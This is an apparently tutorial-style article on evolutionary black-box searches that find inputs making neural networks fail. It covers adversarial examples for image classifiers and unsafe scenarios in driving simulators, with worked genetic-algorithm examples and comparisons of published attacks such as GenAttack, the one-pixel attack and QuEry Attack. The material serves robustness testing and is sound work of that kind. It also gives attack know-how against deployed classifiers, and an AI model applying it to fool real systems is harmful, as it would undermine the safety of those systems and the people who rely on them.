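# Evolutionary search for inputs that make neural networks fail, and how it divides high-dimensional spaces

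## The search problem and the evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search for failure inputs tests neural networks using only their outputs. A *failure input* is an input on which the tested model or system breaks a stated requirement, such as "give this photograph its correct label" or "keep at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front". The search runs the system on each of a population of candidate inputs, keeps those that came closest to causing a failure, and makes new ones by recombining and randomly altering them. Algorithms that work this way are called evolutionary algorithms because they imitate biological evolution. They are a form of *black-box search* because they don't need the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The main alternative, *gradient-based search*, uses derivatives of a loss with respect to the input and normally requires the weights.

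The most studied failure inputs are *adversarial examples*, which are made by slightly changing an input that the model handles correctly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat in a photograph but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixels. Other failure inputs are not altered versions of an original. One example is a simulated street scene in which an automated car comes too close to the vehicle ahead.

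These searches can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Formal verification can prove this for small networks. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that it generally cannot do so for networks with millions of weights, which often leaves black-box testing as the only feasible option. The main difficulty in black-box testing is the number of variables in an image, a recording or a driving scenario. Some methods therefore use cooperative coevolution, which divides the variables among subpopulations that evolve separately and combines their parts for scoring.

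### Failure as an optimisation problem

Write a candidate as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). The search problem is then:

maximise F(x), subject to x ∈ S.

F is the *fitness*, the number by which the algorithm ranks candidates, and S is the set of candidates that the tester allows. For a classifier that gives each class a score, a common fitness is the margin by which the classifier is wrong:

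F(x) = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class).

The margin F(x) is negative when the correct class scores highest and positive when a wrong class does, so any x in S with F(x) > 0 is a failure input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers from such searches, states the same problem with the sign reversed, as a loss to push below zero, and adds a limit of n queries. A *query* is one run of the tested system on one candidate, and search effort is usually measured in queries.

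For adversarial examples, S holds the inputs within a distance ε of the original x₀. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three commonly used distances. L0 is the number of coordinates that differ. For colour images they count pixels instead, and a pixel differs if any of its three colour values does. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on L∞ allows every pixel to change as long as none changes by much. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances captures human perception perfectly. They also distinguish *targeted* examples, which must receive one chosen wrong label, from *untargeted* ones, which can receive any wrong label.

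Some papers instead look for the smallest change that causes an error. Others combine the two aims, causing an error and keeping the change small, in one sum. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, minimise a classification loss plus a constant times the size of the change. They compare their search, which adjusts the image and keeps the weights fixed, with ordinary training, which does the reverse.

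For a driving or flight system, S is a range of valid scenarios, and the fitness is derived from the requirement being tested. For example, one rule in the survey by Corso and colleagues says that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The value at each moment is the larger of two numbers, the horizontal separation minus 500 and the vertical separation minus 100. The smallest value over the whole flight is the flight's *robustness* with respect to the rule. A robustness of 100 means the flight passed comfortably, 5 means it barely passed, and anything below zero means it violated the rule. Robustness with its sign reversed serves as a fitness that distinguishes a narrow pass from a comfortable one, which a pass/fail result can't do. However, variables with large numerical ranges can dominate the result.

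The vector x can hold different kinds of data. In image and speech tests it usually holds raw pixels or audio samples, all of one kind. In simulator tests it mixes real numbers, such as speeds, with codes for categories, such as road types, and its length is partly the tester's choice. For example, weather in the driving simulator CARLA can be ten separate parameters or a single preset. The vector can also hold the weights of a second network that generates disturbances for the tested system. The search then evolves this generator, and its outputs are the failure inputs. Text is a sequence of discrete symbols, and a word cannot be increased by a small amount as a pixel value can, so both the random alterations and the limit on change need different definitions.

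### Kinds of feedback

How well a search can perform depends on the information each query returns. A gradient gives the direction of improvement for every variable at once, so gradient-based search can update a whole image in one step. A score gives only one fitness value per query, but the algorithm can still use scores to rank two candidates that the classifier labels correctly, and an evolutionary algorithm needs only a ranking.

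If the system returns only its final decision, all correctly handled candidates look the same, so selection cannot favor any of them until the first failure appears. Brendel and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with an image that already has the wrong label, which can be random noise in an untargeted search. Their method then takes random steps that reduce the distance to the original image, accepting a step only if the label stays wrong, so distance serves as the fitness measure. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based methods need dozens of queries per adversarial example, while decision-based methods like this one need thousands. That comparison comes from its review of earlier work and is best read as an order of magnitude.

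Transfer attacks are a third group of black-box methods, which the benchmark *BlackboxBench* (2023) lists alongside score-based and decision-based attacks. They compute gradients on a substitute model and rely on the resulting examples also working on the tested model.

A simulator returns a full record of each run, and the tester uses it to compute a graded fitness such as the robustness above. But each query is slow. In the driving experiments in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023), one simulation took about five minutes, and each search was limited to 1,300 simulations. Pedestrians in CARLA also move at random, so the same scenario may pass on one run and fail on the next.

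### One generation of a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is the best-known evolutionary algorithm, and an invented classifier with four variables is enough to show how it works. Let the input be a tiny image of four grey pixels, each between 0 and 1, and let the classifier compute two scores:

dog = 2x₁ + 3x₃

cat = x₂ + 2x₄ + 1.6

The original image shows a cat, and all four of its pixels are 0.5. Its scores are 2.5 for dog and 3.1 for cat, so the label is correct and the fitness is −0.6. The limit is L∞ ≤ 0.1, and to keep the arithmetic short, each pixel may change only by −0.1, 0 or +0.1. The algorithm has access to the two scores but not the formulas.

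| Candidate | Changes to x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Dog | Cat | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, 0 | 2.4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| b | +0.1, 0, 0, −0.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| c | −0.1, 0, +0.1, 0 | 2.6 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| d | 0, −0.1, 0, +0.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| Child 1 | +0.1, 0, +0.1, −0.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Child 2 | −0.1, −0.1, 0, −0.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 |

Candidates a to d are the random first population, and scoring them takes four queries. The algorithm then selects each parent by *tournament*, drawing two candidates at random and keeping the fitter. If it draws a with b and then c with d, the parents are b and c. *Crossover* cuts both parents after the second pixel and swaps the ends. Child 1 gets b's first half and c's second half, (+0.1, 0, +0.1, 0), and child 2 gets the remaining halves, (−0.1, 0, 0, −0.1). *Mutation* then changes one random pixel in each child. Here,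 the fourth pixel of child 1 and the second pixel of child 2 both go from 0 to −0.1. Scoring the children takes two more queries.

Child 1 has a positive fitness, so it is an adversarial example and the search stops. Its distance from the original is 3 in L0, about 0.17 in L2 and 0.1 in L∞. If neither child had succeeded, the algorithm would have formed a new population, for instance from b, c and the two children, and repeated the cycle.

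The mutation here was lucky. Only two of the 81 possible candidates are failures, so random guessing would need about 40 tries on average, and a typical run of the genetic algorithm would need more than six queries. If the network had returned only labels instead of scores, it would have labeled a, b, c and d all as "cat", and the choice of parents would have been arbitrary.

Published versions keep this cycle and change the operators. Sharifi and colleagues add random noise to the real-valued variables, redraw the integer ones, and repair any impossible child, such as one in which a detected object lies outside the camera frame. In *An Improved Genetic Algorithm and Its Application in Neural Network Adversarial Attack*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2021) try every possible cut point in crossover and keep the fittest child. They report that this reduces the number of generations. However, each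 cut point requires a fitness evaluation, so a single child of a 784-variable image takes 784 queries before mutation, and the number of generations is a poor measure of how much computation such a search takes.

For each candidate, differential evolution picks three others at random, adds a multiple of the difference between two of them to the third, and copies some coordinates of the result into the candidate. The new version replaces the old one if its fitness is at least as good. Because the steps are based on differences between candidates, they are large while the population is spread out and shrink as it gathers. Modern evolution strategies draw all candidates from a normal distribution, move its centre towards the fitter ones and adjust the step size as they go. The best-known, CMA-ES, also learns which variables should change together.

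### The size of the space

Real inputs are far larger than four pixels. A colour image of h × w pixels has 3hw variables, and a second of audio sampled at r hertz has r. Sharifi and colleagues' driving test has 29 variables. Seven describe the scenario, and eleven describe each of two obstacles as the car's detection software reports them. The last column of the table below shows the number of candidates if each variable could take only two values, the coarsest grid possible.

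| Input | Variables | Candidates at two values each |
|---|---|---|
| Driving test (Sharifi and colleagues) | 29 | about 5 × 10⁸ |
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 grey (MNIST) | 784 | about 10²³⁶ |
| Small colour image, 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | about 10⁹²⁵ |
| One second of audio at 16 kHz | 16,000 | about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | about 10⁴⁵³¹³ |

Even the smallest of these grids is too large to search exhaustively. At five minutes per simulation, the driving grid would take about 5,000 years on one machine. Cleverer sampling does not help in general. If the tester knows only a limit on how fast a function can change, the number of evaluations needed to guarantee a near-optimal point grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is true of both random and adaptive methods, including evolutionary algorithms.

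Finding one failure is much easier than covering the space. If a share q of the allowed inputs are failures, N independent random samples include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For a given q, this probability does not depend on the number of variables. With q at one per cent, 300 samples include a failure about 95 per cent of the time, whether x has 29 variables or 150,528. With q at one in a million, the same probability requires about three million samples, so fitness has to guide the search.

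In the driving experiments, Sharifi and colleagues counted the distinct solutions each method found near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. At one middling setting of their thresholds, and with the same budget of 1,300 simulations, random search found an average of 0.5 and a standard genetic algorithm found 66.7. Some of that gap comes from the measure itself, because a point counts only when enough tested neighbours make the local failure rate fairly certain, and random points seldom have close neighbours.

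A search can also succeed because few directions matter. If the boundary between two classes is flat near x₀, at distance r, the shortest change that crosses it has length r and is perpendicular to it. A typical random direction in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length pointing that way, so a change in that direction must be about √d times longer, or 50 times for d = 2,500. If only one random draw in a hundred needs to cross, the factor falls to roughly 21, because some draws point more directly at the boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a factor of at least 15 for a linear classifier with that many dimensions. Random noise is therefore poor at finding small adversarial changes, and the gap widens as the number of dimensions grows. But any movement towards the boundary raises the score, and selection can accumulate many slight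 movements. Real networks are not linear, so the argument holds only for small changes around one input.

The same arithmetic shows how much larger a change must be when the search covers fewer variables. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers changes confined to a random subspace of m dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the smallest such change that crosses it is about √(d/m) times the smallest change overall. For a 224 × 224 colour image and m = 1,000, the change must be about 12 times as large, but the search has 150 times fewer variables. Directions chosen with some knowledge of images can do better than random ones. One of the most query-efficient score-based attacks that *Random Logit Scaling* describes is a random search that changes square patches of pixels and uses no population.

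## Evolving the whole input at once

The simplest way to apply an evolutionary algorithm to an image is to put every pixel value in one vector and evolve whole images. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) did this with a genetic algorithm that keeps only six images at a time. Their search needed a median of about 11,000 queries to find a targeted adversarial example for a photograph classifier, while the black-box method they compared it with needed more than two million. Later methods need a few hundred queries or fewer for the easier, untargeted search, largely because they restrict the changes they try.

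### How GenAttack works

GenAttack searches for an image that the network gives a chosen wrong label t and that differs from the original by at most δ in L∞. It starts from six copies of the original, each with random noise between −δ and δ added to every pixel value. Each generation has five steps.

1. The algorithm runs the classifier on every candidate and computes its fitness, log p(t) − log(sum of p over all other classes), where p is the probability that the classifier gives a class. If the fittest candidate already has the label t, the search ends.
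2. The fittest candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, a rule known as elitism.
3. For each of the five remaining places, the algorithm draws two parents at random. A candidate's chance of selection is proportional to exp(fitness/τ), and a smaller τ favours the fittest more strongly.
4. Crossover builds a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other at random.
5. Mutation picks each pixel value with probability ρ and adds noise between −αδ and αδ. Any value that is now more than δ from the original goes back to the limit.

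Because the probabilities add up to one, this fitness is the log-odds of the target class. Increasing the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent raises fitness about as much as increasing it from 10 to 18 per cent, so selection can work even when the target is very unlikely.

As printed, the crossover rule can favor the less fit parent. It takes a share fitness₁/(fitness₁ + fitness₂) of the pixels from the first parent, but fitness is measured in log-odds, which are negative when the target has less than half the probability. With fitnesses of −2 and −6, the fitter parent would supply only a quarter of the pixels. The rule works as intended if the selection probabilities from step 3 replace the raw fitnesses.

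Six is a very small population. In a test on 20 images, larger populations finished in fewer generations but used more queries in total.

These settings, with ρ fixed at 0.05 and α at 1, were enough for the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is harder. The classifier Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. For these images, Alzantot and colleagues started with ρ at 0.5 and α at 0.4, and multiplied both by 0.9 whenever the best fitness had not improved for 100 generations, down to minimums of 0.1 and 0.15. The search therefore makes large changes early and smaller ones once it stalls. They also evolved the noise on a coarser grid and enlarged it to full size by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest grid values. The paper gives the reduced size only as 96. If this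 is the side of a square grid, the search has 27,648 variables, about a tenth of the original number.

### The comparison with ZOO

ZOO, then the leading black-box method, estimates a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes two queries per value. The table shows success rates and median queries for targeted search. "Plain" is the genetic algorithm without the two changes made for ImageNet.

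| Classifier | L∞ limit | ZOO | Plain | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 98%, 2,118,222 | – | 100%, 996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 | – | 96.5%, 804 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 18%, 2,611,456 | 100%, 97,493 | 100%, 11,081 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 0.05 | 6%, 3,584,623 | 93%, 163,995 | 95%, 21,966 |

Alzantot and colleagues claim that GenAttack needs 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3, although the ratio from their table is 236. They compare median query counts over successful runs only. ZOO succeeded on 18 of the 100 photographs and GenAttack on all 100, so the two medians describe different sets of images, and ZOO's 18 were probably among the easier ones. The methods also have different aims, since ZOO tries to keep the L2 size of the change small, whereas GenAttack only has to stay within an L∞ limit.

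The plain genetic algorithm accounts for a factor of about 27 in this comparison, and the two changes for ImageNet account for another factor of about 9. The table doesn't show how much of that second factor came from the coarse grid and how much from the adaptive mutation.

ZOO was soon outdated as a baseline. Two methods from the same year also estimate gradients but use fewer queries, with medians of 13,099 and 14,737 on Inception-v3. GenAttack used 15 and 25 per cent fewer queries than these methods, respectively. Most of the factor of 236 therefore reflects the number of queries ZOO needs to estimate gradients one value at a time, rather than an advantage of evolutionary search.

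GenAttack had a clearer advantage against defences that interfere with gradients. Some classifiers compress an image or reduce its number of colours before classifying it, which makes the score change in jumps. GenAttack succeeded on 95 per cent of ImageNet images after colour reduction and 89 per cent after JPEG compression, compared with 8 per cent and 0 per cent for ZOO. The JPEG test allowed changes three times as large as those in the main experiment. Another defence deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, so the score differs from run to run. To account for this, Alzantot and colleagues averaged the scores from 32 queries for each fitness value. Success on CIFAR-10 fell to 70 per cent, with a median of about 188,000 queries.

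### Changing a single pixel

A year earlier, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) had made the opposite choice in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changing only one pixel but setting no limit on the size of the change. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search uses differential evolution without crossover, with a population of 400 candidates and at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

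For a 32 × 32 colour image, the search covers 1,024 three-dimensional slices of the full space, one for each pixel, all passing through the original image. Searching over five variables is easy, but these slices may contain no failures.

Su and colleagues report success on 69, 73 and 64 per cent of images for three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The images came from a version of the test set that the competition site Kaggle had altered, for example by blurring or rotating images or adding bad pixels. On the original test set, in what they describe as a more limited scenario, the rates were 23, 35 and 31 per cent. For AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the rate was 16 per cent. The Kaggle experiment also ran nine targeted searches on each image, one per wrong class, and counted the image as a success if any of them worked. An image could therefore take more than 360,000 queries, even though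 each search had few variables.

Allowing a few more pixels makes the change less visible. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) reports a five-pixel version whose fitness function includes the size of the change. The average distortion was about 19 on a colour scale of 0 to 255.

One-pixel failures and ordinary adversarial examples mostly do not overlap. An L∞ limit of 0.05 rules out turning a pixel from black to white, and a one-pixel limit rules out faint noise over the whole image. According to *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a network vulnerable to one kind may not be vulnerable to the other. A low success rate in one search is therefore weak evidence about the success rate of the other.

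### Three evolution strategies

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three evolutionary algorithms, keeping the rest of the set-up the same, to find which works best. The (1+1)-ES keeps one parent, makes one child by adding random noise, and keeps the better of the two. Natural evolution strategies (NES) use the scores of random changes to estimate which way to move the centre of the search. The third algorithm, CMA-ES, used 25 candidates per generation. All three evolved a 32 × 32 colour grid, with each cell covering a block of 7 × 7 pixels, and could use up to 10,000 queries per image.

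| Success rate | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, limit 0.05 | 80.2% | 94.9% | 100% |
| Inception-v3, limit 0.05 | 69.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% |
| ResNet-50, limit 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, limit 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, targeted | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

The algorithms differ mainly on difficult images. In an easy setting, VGG-16 with a limit of 0.05, the median search took three queries with every method, so random noise on a coarse grid was usually enough. On ResNet-50, the (1+1)-ES averaged only 89 queries when it succeeded, but it used all 10,000 without success on 29 per cent of images. It seems to succeed quickly or get stuck. CMA-ES averaged 281 queries when it succeeded and almost never failed.

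Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES does better because of its population, but say this needs further work. Their comparison can't settle this, because CMA-ES differs from the other two methods in more than its population. Their version of NES also drew only one random change per generation, so it had nothing to average over. CMA-ES may also do better because it learns which variables should change together, but a full covariance matrix for 3,072 variables has about 4.7 million separate entries, and 10,000 fitness values can determine only a small part of it. For a full 224 × 224 image the matrix would have 11 billion entries, so this form of CMA-ES needs a space with fewer dimensions.

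### QuEry Attack

In *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) kept the full-size image but designed the random changes to suit convolutional networks, which process an image through small square filters. The fitness function of their untargeted algorithm, QuEry Attack, combines the classification margin with a penalty on the L2 size of the change.

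The first 70 candidates have vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour value shifted by the full amount allowed. Parents come from tournaments of 25, which is strong selection for a population of 70. Crossover swaps a run of pixels between two parents. Mutation picks a random square and pushes each of its colour channels to the upper or lower limit. The squares start at a tenth of the image's area, or 71 pixels on a side for a 224 × 224 image. Their area halves at set query counts, starting with 40 and 200.

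Lapid and colleagues compared it with Square Attack, the random search with square patches mentioned earlier. They had taken their rule for the size of the squares from that attack. They used 200 images per test and allowed up to 84,000 queries on ImageNet and 42,000 on CIFAR-10. The table gives success rates and median queries at their strictest limit, 6/255, or about 0.024.

| Data and network | QuEry Attack | Square Attack |
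|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 |

The QuEry Attack paper describes the method's performance as superior. On ImageNet, QuEry Attack and Square Attack perform similarly, and on CIFAR-10 QuEry Attack is better on two networks but has a lower success rate on the third. Square Attack has no population or crossover, so the ImageNet results suggest that these add little once the mutations are well chosen.

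At looser limits, the searches involved little evolution. With a limit of 12 out of 255, the median on ImageNet was 22 queries or fewer. The first generation alone contains 70 candidates, so most of those searches ended before selection began, which shows how effective the stripes are. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples took more queries to fool. On one such ImageNet network, QuEry Attack succeeded on 93.5 per cent of images at the strictest limit, with a median of 1,187 queries.

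*Random Logit Scaling* reports that the best score-based methods need dozens of queries, so GenAttack's figures are now mainly of historical interest, though its targeted task is harder than the untargeted one. The undefended ImageNet networks in all these experiments date from 2016 or earlier, so the query counts are a poor guide to how easily a current system fails. They are still useful for comparing search methods on the same network.

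### Smaller search spaces and the failures they exclude

The most common way to shrink the space is to use a coarse grid. A single variable changes all the pixels in a grid cell, which excludes every pattern finer than a cell. Suppose that raising each of four neighbouring pixels in a cell by a small amount ε changes the fitness by 3ε, −2ε, ε and −2ε. Raising all four together gains nothing because the effects cancel, whereas raising the first and third and lowering the other two by the same amount would gain 8ε.

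The grid of Qiu and colleagues has cells of 7 × 7 pixels, so it cannot represent a change to a single pixel or the one-pixel stripes that work well for Lapid and colleagues. Bilinear interpolation, which GenAttack uses, smooths the transitions between grid values, so it also excludes sharp edges. Both searches still succeeded on nearly every image at a limit of 0.05, so coarse failures are common in these networks at that limit. At 0.01, CMA-ES found no failure for about one image in six. Those images may have only fine-grained failures, or the search may have run out of queries.

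QuEry Attack's operators restrict the search even though it has no grid. Every stripe and square uses the largest shift allowed, so apart from clipping at black and white, each pixel value ends up at its original level or at one of the two limits. Lapid and colleagues noticed that most of their adversarial examples lay on the edge of the allowed region anyway. The search can't find failures that need a moderate change to some pixels and that a larger change would undo.

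Another approach is to search only the part of the image that matters most to the classifier. In *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2021) present LMOA, which uses class activation mapping to mark the regions that contribute most to a network's decision. This mapping requires access to the inside of a network, so they compute it on SqueezeNet, a small substitute, and assume that the tested network relies on much the same regions. The search then changes only the marked pixels.

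LMOA treats the probability of the correct class and the L2 size of the change as separate objectives. It keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both, and finally picks a small change that causes an error. Each candidate consists of two lists, one of which pixel values to change and one of how much to change them. During the search, LMOA trains two small networks to compress these lists and applies some of its crossover and mutation to the compressed versions. This shrinks the search space a second time, in a way that depends on which candidates have done well.

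On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LMOA reduced the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 77 per cent to zero and of Inception-v3 from 78 per cent to zero, using 10,000 queries per image (50 candidates over 200 generations). ZOO left them with 10 and 12 per cent accuracy after more than 220,000 queries. However, LMOA favours small changes but sets no fixed limit on their size, so its results are not comparable with success rates under an L∞ limit. The evidence for the mask is weak, because Wang and colleagues tested the search with and without it on only one photograph, where the masked version produced less visible noise.

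With the mask, the search can't find failures caused by changes to the background. A classifier may rely partly on water to recognise a ship, for example, and a mask that covers only the hull would miss errors caused by changing the water. The risk is greater if the substitute network relies on different regions of the image from the tested network. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which changes to the foreground fooled a classifier and changes to the background did not, but that doesn't rule out background failures in other networks.

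### Effective dimension

A search can be easier than its number of variables suggests. In the previous section's four-pixel classifier, the fitness is 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 1.6. All four pixels affect it, but only movement along the direction (2, −1, 3, −2) changes its value. For example, raising x₁ by 0.05 and x₂ by 0.1 has no effect. This problem's *effective dimension*, the number of directions that noticeably change the fitness, is one.

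*Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) uses a related idea to explain how genetic algorithms can train networks with millions of weights. The search is over weights rather than inputs, but much of the mathematics applies to any smooth function. The algorithm keeps one parent with N variables and minimises a loss U, the negative of fitness. In each generation it makes M children by adding normal noise of size σ to every variable, and the best child replaces the parent unless the child's loss is higher.

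If σ is small, each child's loss changes by about σ|∇U|u, where |∇U| is the length of the gradient and u is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The number u measures how far the mutation went along the gradient. Its distribution doesn't depend on the number of variables, N, so half of all mutations lower the loss. Selection keeps the child with the most negative u. The part of its mutation perpendicular to the gradient is random and averages to zero, so on average the algorithm follows the gradient downhill without computing it. Whitelam checked this on a network with 241 weights, where the average loss over 480 runs closely followed that of gradient descent until the gradient became too small for the approximation to hold.

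The sideways movement does have a cost when the surface curves. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_N are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions. For one child per generation and the best choice of σ, Whitelam estimates that the genetic algorithm is slower than gradient descent by a factor of

S = 2π × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N) / λ_max.

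The fraction is the *effective rank* of the Hessian. If all directions curve equally, it equals N, which gives the classical result that the search slows in proportion to the number of variables. If a few directions curve strongly and the rest are almost flat, it can be far smaller. Whitelam cites measurements in which the kth largest eigenvalue of a neural network's Hessian falls roughly as 1/kᵃ, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3. His formula then gives these slowdowns:

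| Exponent a | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal curvature) | 6,300 | 6,300,000 |
| 0.8 | 97 | 470 |
| 1.0 | 47 | 90 |
| 1.3 | 22 | 24 |

This part of the argument assumes that the curvatures near the search path are fixed and all positive. Real networks can violate both conditions, and Whitelam calls the result a scaling argument, not a proof. His simulations support the formula on quadratic surfaces, which satisfy the assumptions by construction. The measured exponents describe how the loss varies with a network's weights, and the paper does not address whether a classifier's score has a similarly concentrated Hessian with respect to the input pixels.

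The theory also favours small populations. For large M, progress per generation grows only as the square root of ln M. With 25 children, a generation makes about five times the progress of a single child but uses 25 times as many queries. This agrees with GenAttack's use of few candidates. In Qiu and colleagues' results, CMA-ES with 25 candidates easily beat the (1+1)-ES, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, which describes steady progress on a smooth slope. The (1+1)-ES lost mainly on images where it stopped making progress.

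Extra variables make the search for adversarial examples harder even when the effective rank is low, because the search must also stay close to the original image. For example, a linear fitness has no curvature. With one child per generation, Whitelam's equations give an expected progress of σn/√(2π) along its gradient after n generations, and a sideways displacement of about σ√(nN/2). The total change is then √(1 + πN/n) times as long as the shortest change with the same effect. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 10,000 queries, this factor is about 7.

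A grid with 3,072 variables reduces the factor to 1.4, but the search can then follow only the part of the gradient that the grid can represent. If this part makes up a share s of the gradient's squared length, the factor becomes 1.4/√s. The grid produces a smaller change than the full search only if s is above about 4 per cent. A random set of 3,072 directions would have a share of about 2 per cent and a factor of nearly 10, which is worse than searching the full space. Shrinking the space therefore helps only when the remaining directions capture more of the gradient than random ones would. The savings in GenAttack suggest that coarse grids do this for photograph classifiers.

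The width of the region that counts as a success also matters, and genetic algorithms and evolution strategies respond to it differently. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) evolved the weights of networks to control simulated systems while the task kept changing. The networks had between 371 and 1.1 million weights. Their genetic algorithm keeps the best networks in a population. Their evolution strategy keeps one network, scores many randomly altered copies and moves towards the better ones, so it improves the copies' average score. They measured width by altering a solution's weights by increasing amounts until half of the altered networks failed the task. The evolution strategy found the widest regions of any method they tested. The genetic algorithm found narrower regions, and its population was more spread out.

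The spread helped when the task changed abruptly. On two control problems where the new task reversed the meaning of the actions, all copies in the evolution strategy scored almost the same after the change, so the strategy had no direction to follow and learned only one of the two versions. The genetic algorithm learned both. It scored highest on newly learned tasks in 10 of 18 settings, but in every setting it forgot earlier tasks more than the evolution strategy did.

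If the same difference holds for inputs, an evolution strategy will tend to find failures that persist under small further changes, while a genetic algorithm is more likely to keep a failure that occupies only a small region of the input space. The experiments tested weights, so this remains a conjecture for images.

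## Dividing the input among cooperating subpopulations

Coarse grids and masks make a search smaller by ruling out some inputs. Cooperative coevolution instead keeps every variable and gives each group of variables its own subpopulation. Each member of a subpopulation is only part of an input, such as the values of one strip of pixels, so the tested system can't run on it alone. To score a member, the algorithm combines it with *collaborators*, which are members of the other subpopulations, and runs the system on the complete input.

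The method dates from 1994. In *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization*, Potter and De Jong compared it with an ordinary genetic algorithm on mathematical functions and described the results as encouraging. They called the subpopulations species, a word that other work on evolutionary search uses for clusters of similar complete candidates.

### The algorithm

Many versions store one complete candidate, the *context vector*, and use it to score every part. As Chen, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Surrogate-Assisted Variable Grouping Algorithm for General Large Scale Global Optimization Problems*, describe it, the algorithm copies the context vector, replaces one group's values with a new part, and evaluates the copy. A version that works on one group at a time looks like this:

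```
divide the n variables into k groups
choose a complete candidate c as the context vector and compute F(c)
create a subpopulation of N parts for each group
repeat until F(c) > 0 or no queries remain:
    for each group i:
        for each part p in subpopulation i:
            copy c and replace the values of group i with p
            run the system on the copy and compute its fitness
            assign that fitness to p
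        if the best part scored higher than F(c), store it in c
        select, recombine and mutate the parts in subpopulation i
return c
```

Selection, crossover and mutation are the same as in an undivided search, except that they act on short vectors. Parts from different groups never cross over with each other and affect each other only through the joint scores.

The number of groups can also change during the search. Potter and De Jong's *Evolving Neural Networks with Collaborative Species* adds subpopulations as the problem requires. *Sustainable Cooperative Coevolution with a Multi-Armed Bandit* (2013) describes an algorithm that, whenever progress stalls, removes subpopulations that contribute little and adds a new one. Changing the number of groups suits solutions whose number of components isn't fixed, such as neural networks. An image needs a value for every pixel, so a search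 over images can regroup the pixels but can't drop any.

### One cycle by hand

The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows how the context vector changes. If d₁ to d₄ are the changes to the four pixels, the fitness is

F = −0.6 + 2d₁ − d₂ + 3d₃ − 2d₄.

Let group A hold the first two pixels and group B the last two. The fitness is then a constant plus one term for each group, (2d₁ − d₂) and (3d₃ − 2d₄). A function of this form is *additively separable*. As before, each pixel may change by −0.1, 0 or +0.1. The context vector starts as the unchanged image, and each subpopulation has three parts.

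| Step | Context vector before | Parts tried and their joint fitness | Context vector after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | (0, 0, 0, 0), F = −0.6 | (+0.1, +0.1): −0.5<br>(+0.1, 0): −0.4<br>(−0.1, −0.1): −0.7 | (+0.1, 0, 0, 0), F = −0.4 |
| Group B | (+0.1, 0, 0, 0), F = −0.4 | (0, −0.1): −0.2<br>(+0.1, +0.1): −0.3<br>(−0.1, −0.1): −0.5 | (+0.1, 0, 0, −0.1), F = −0.2 |

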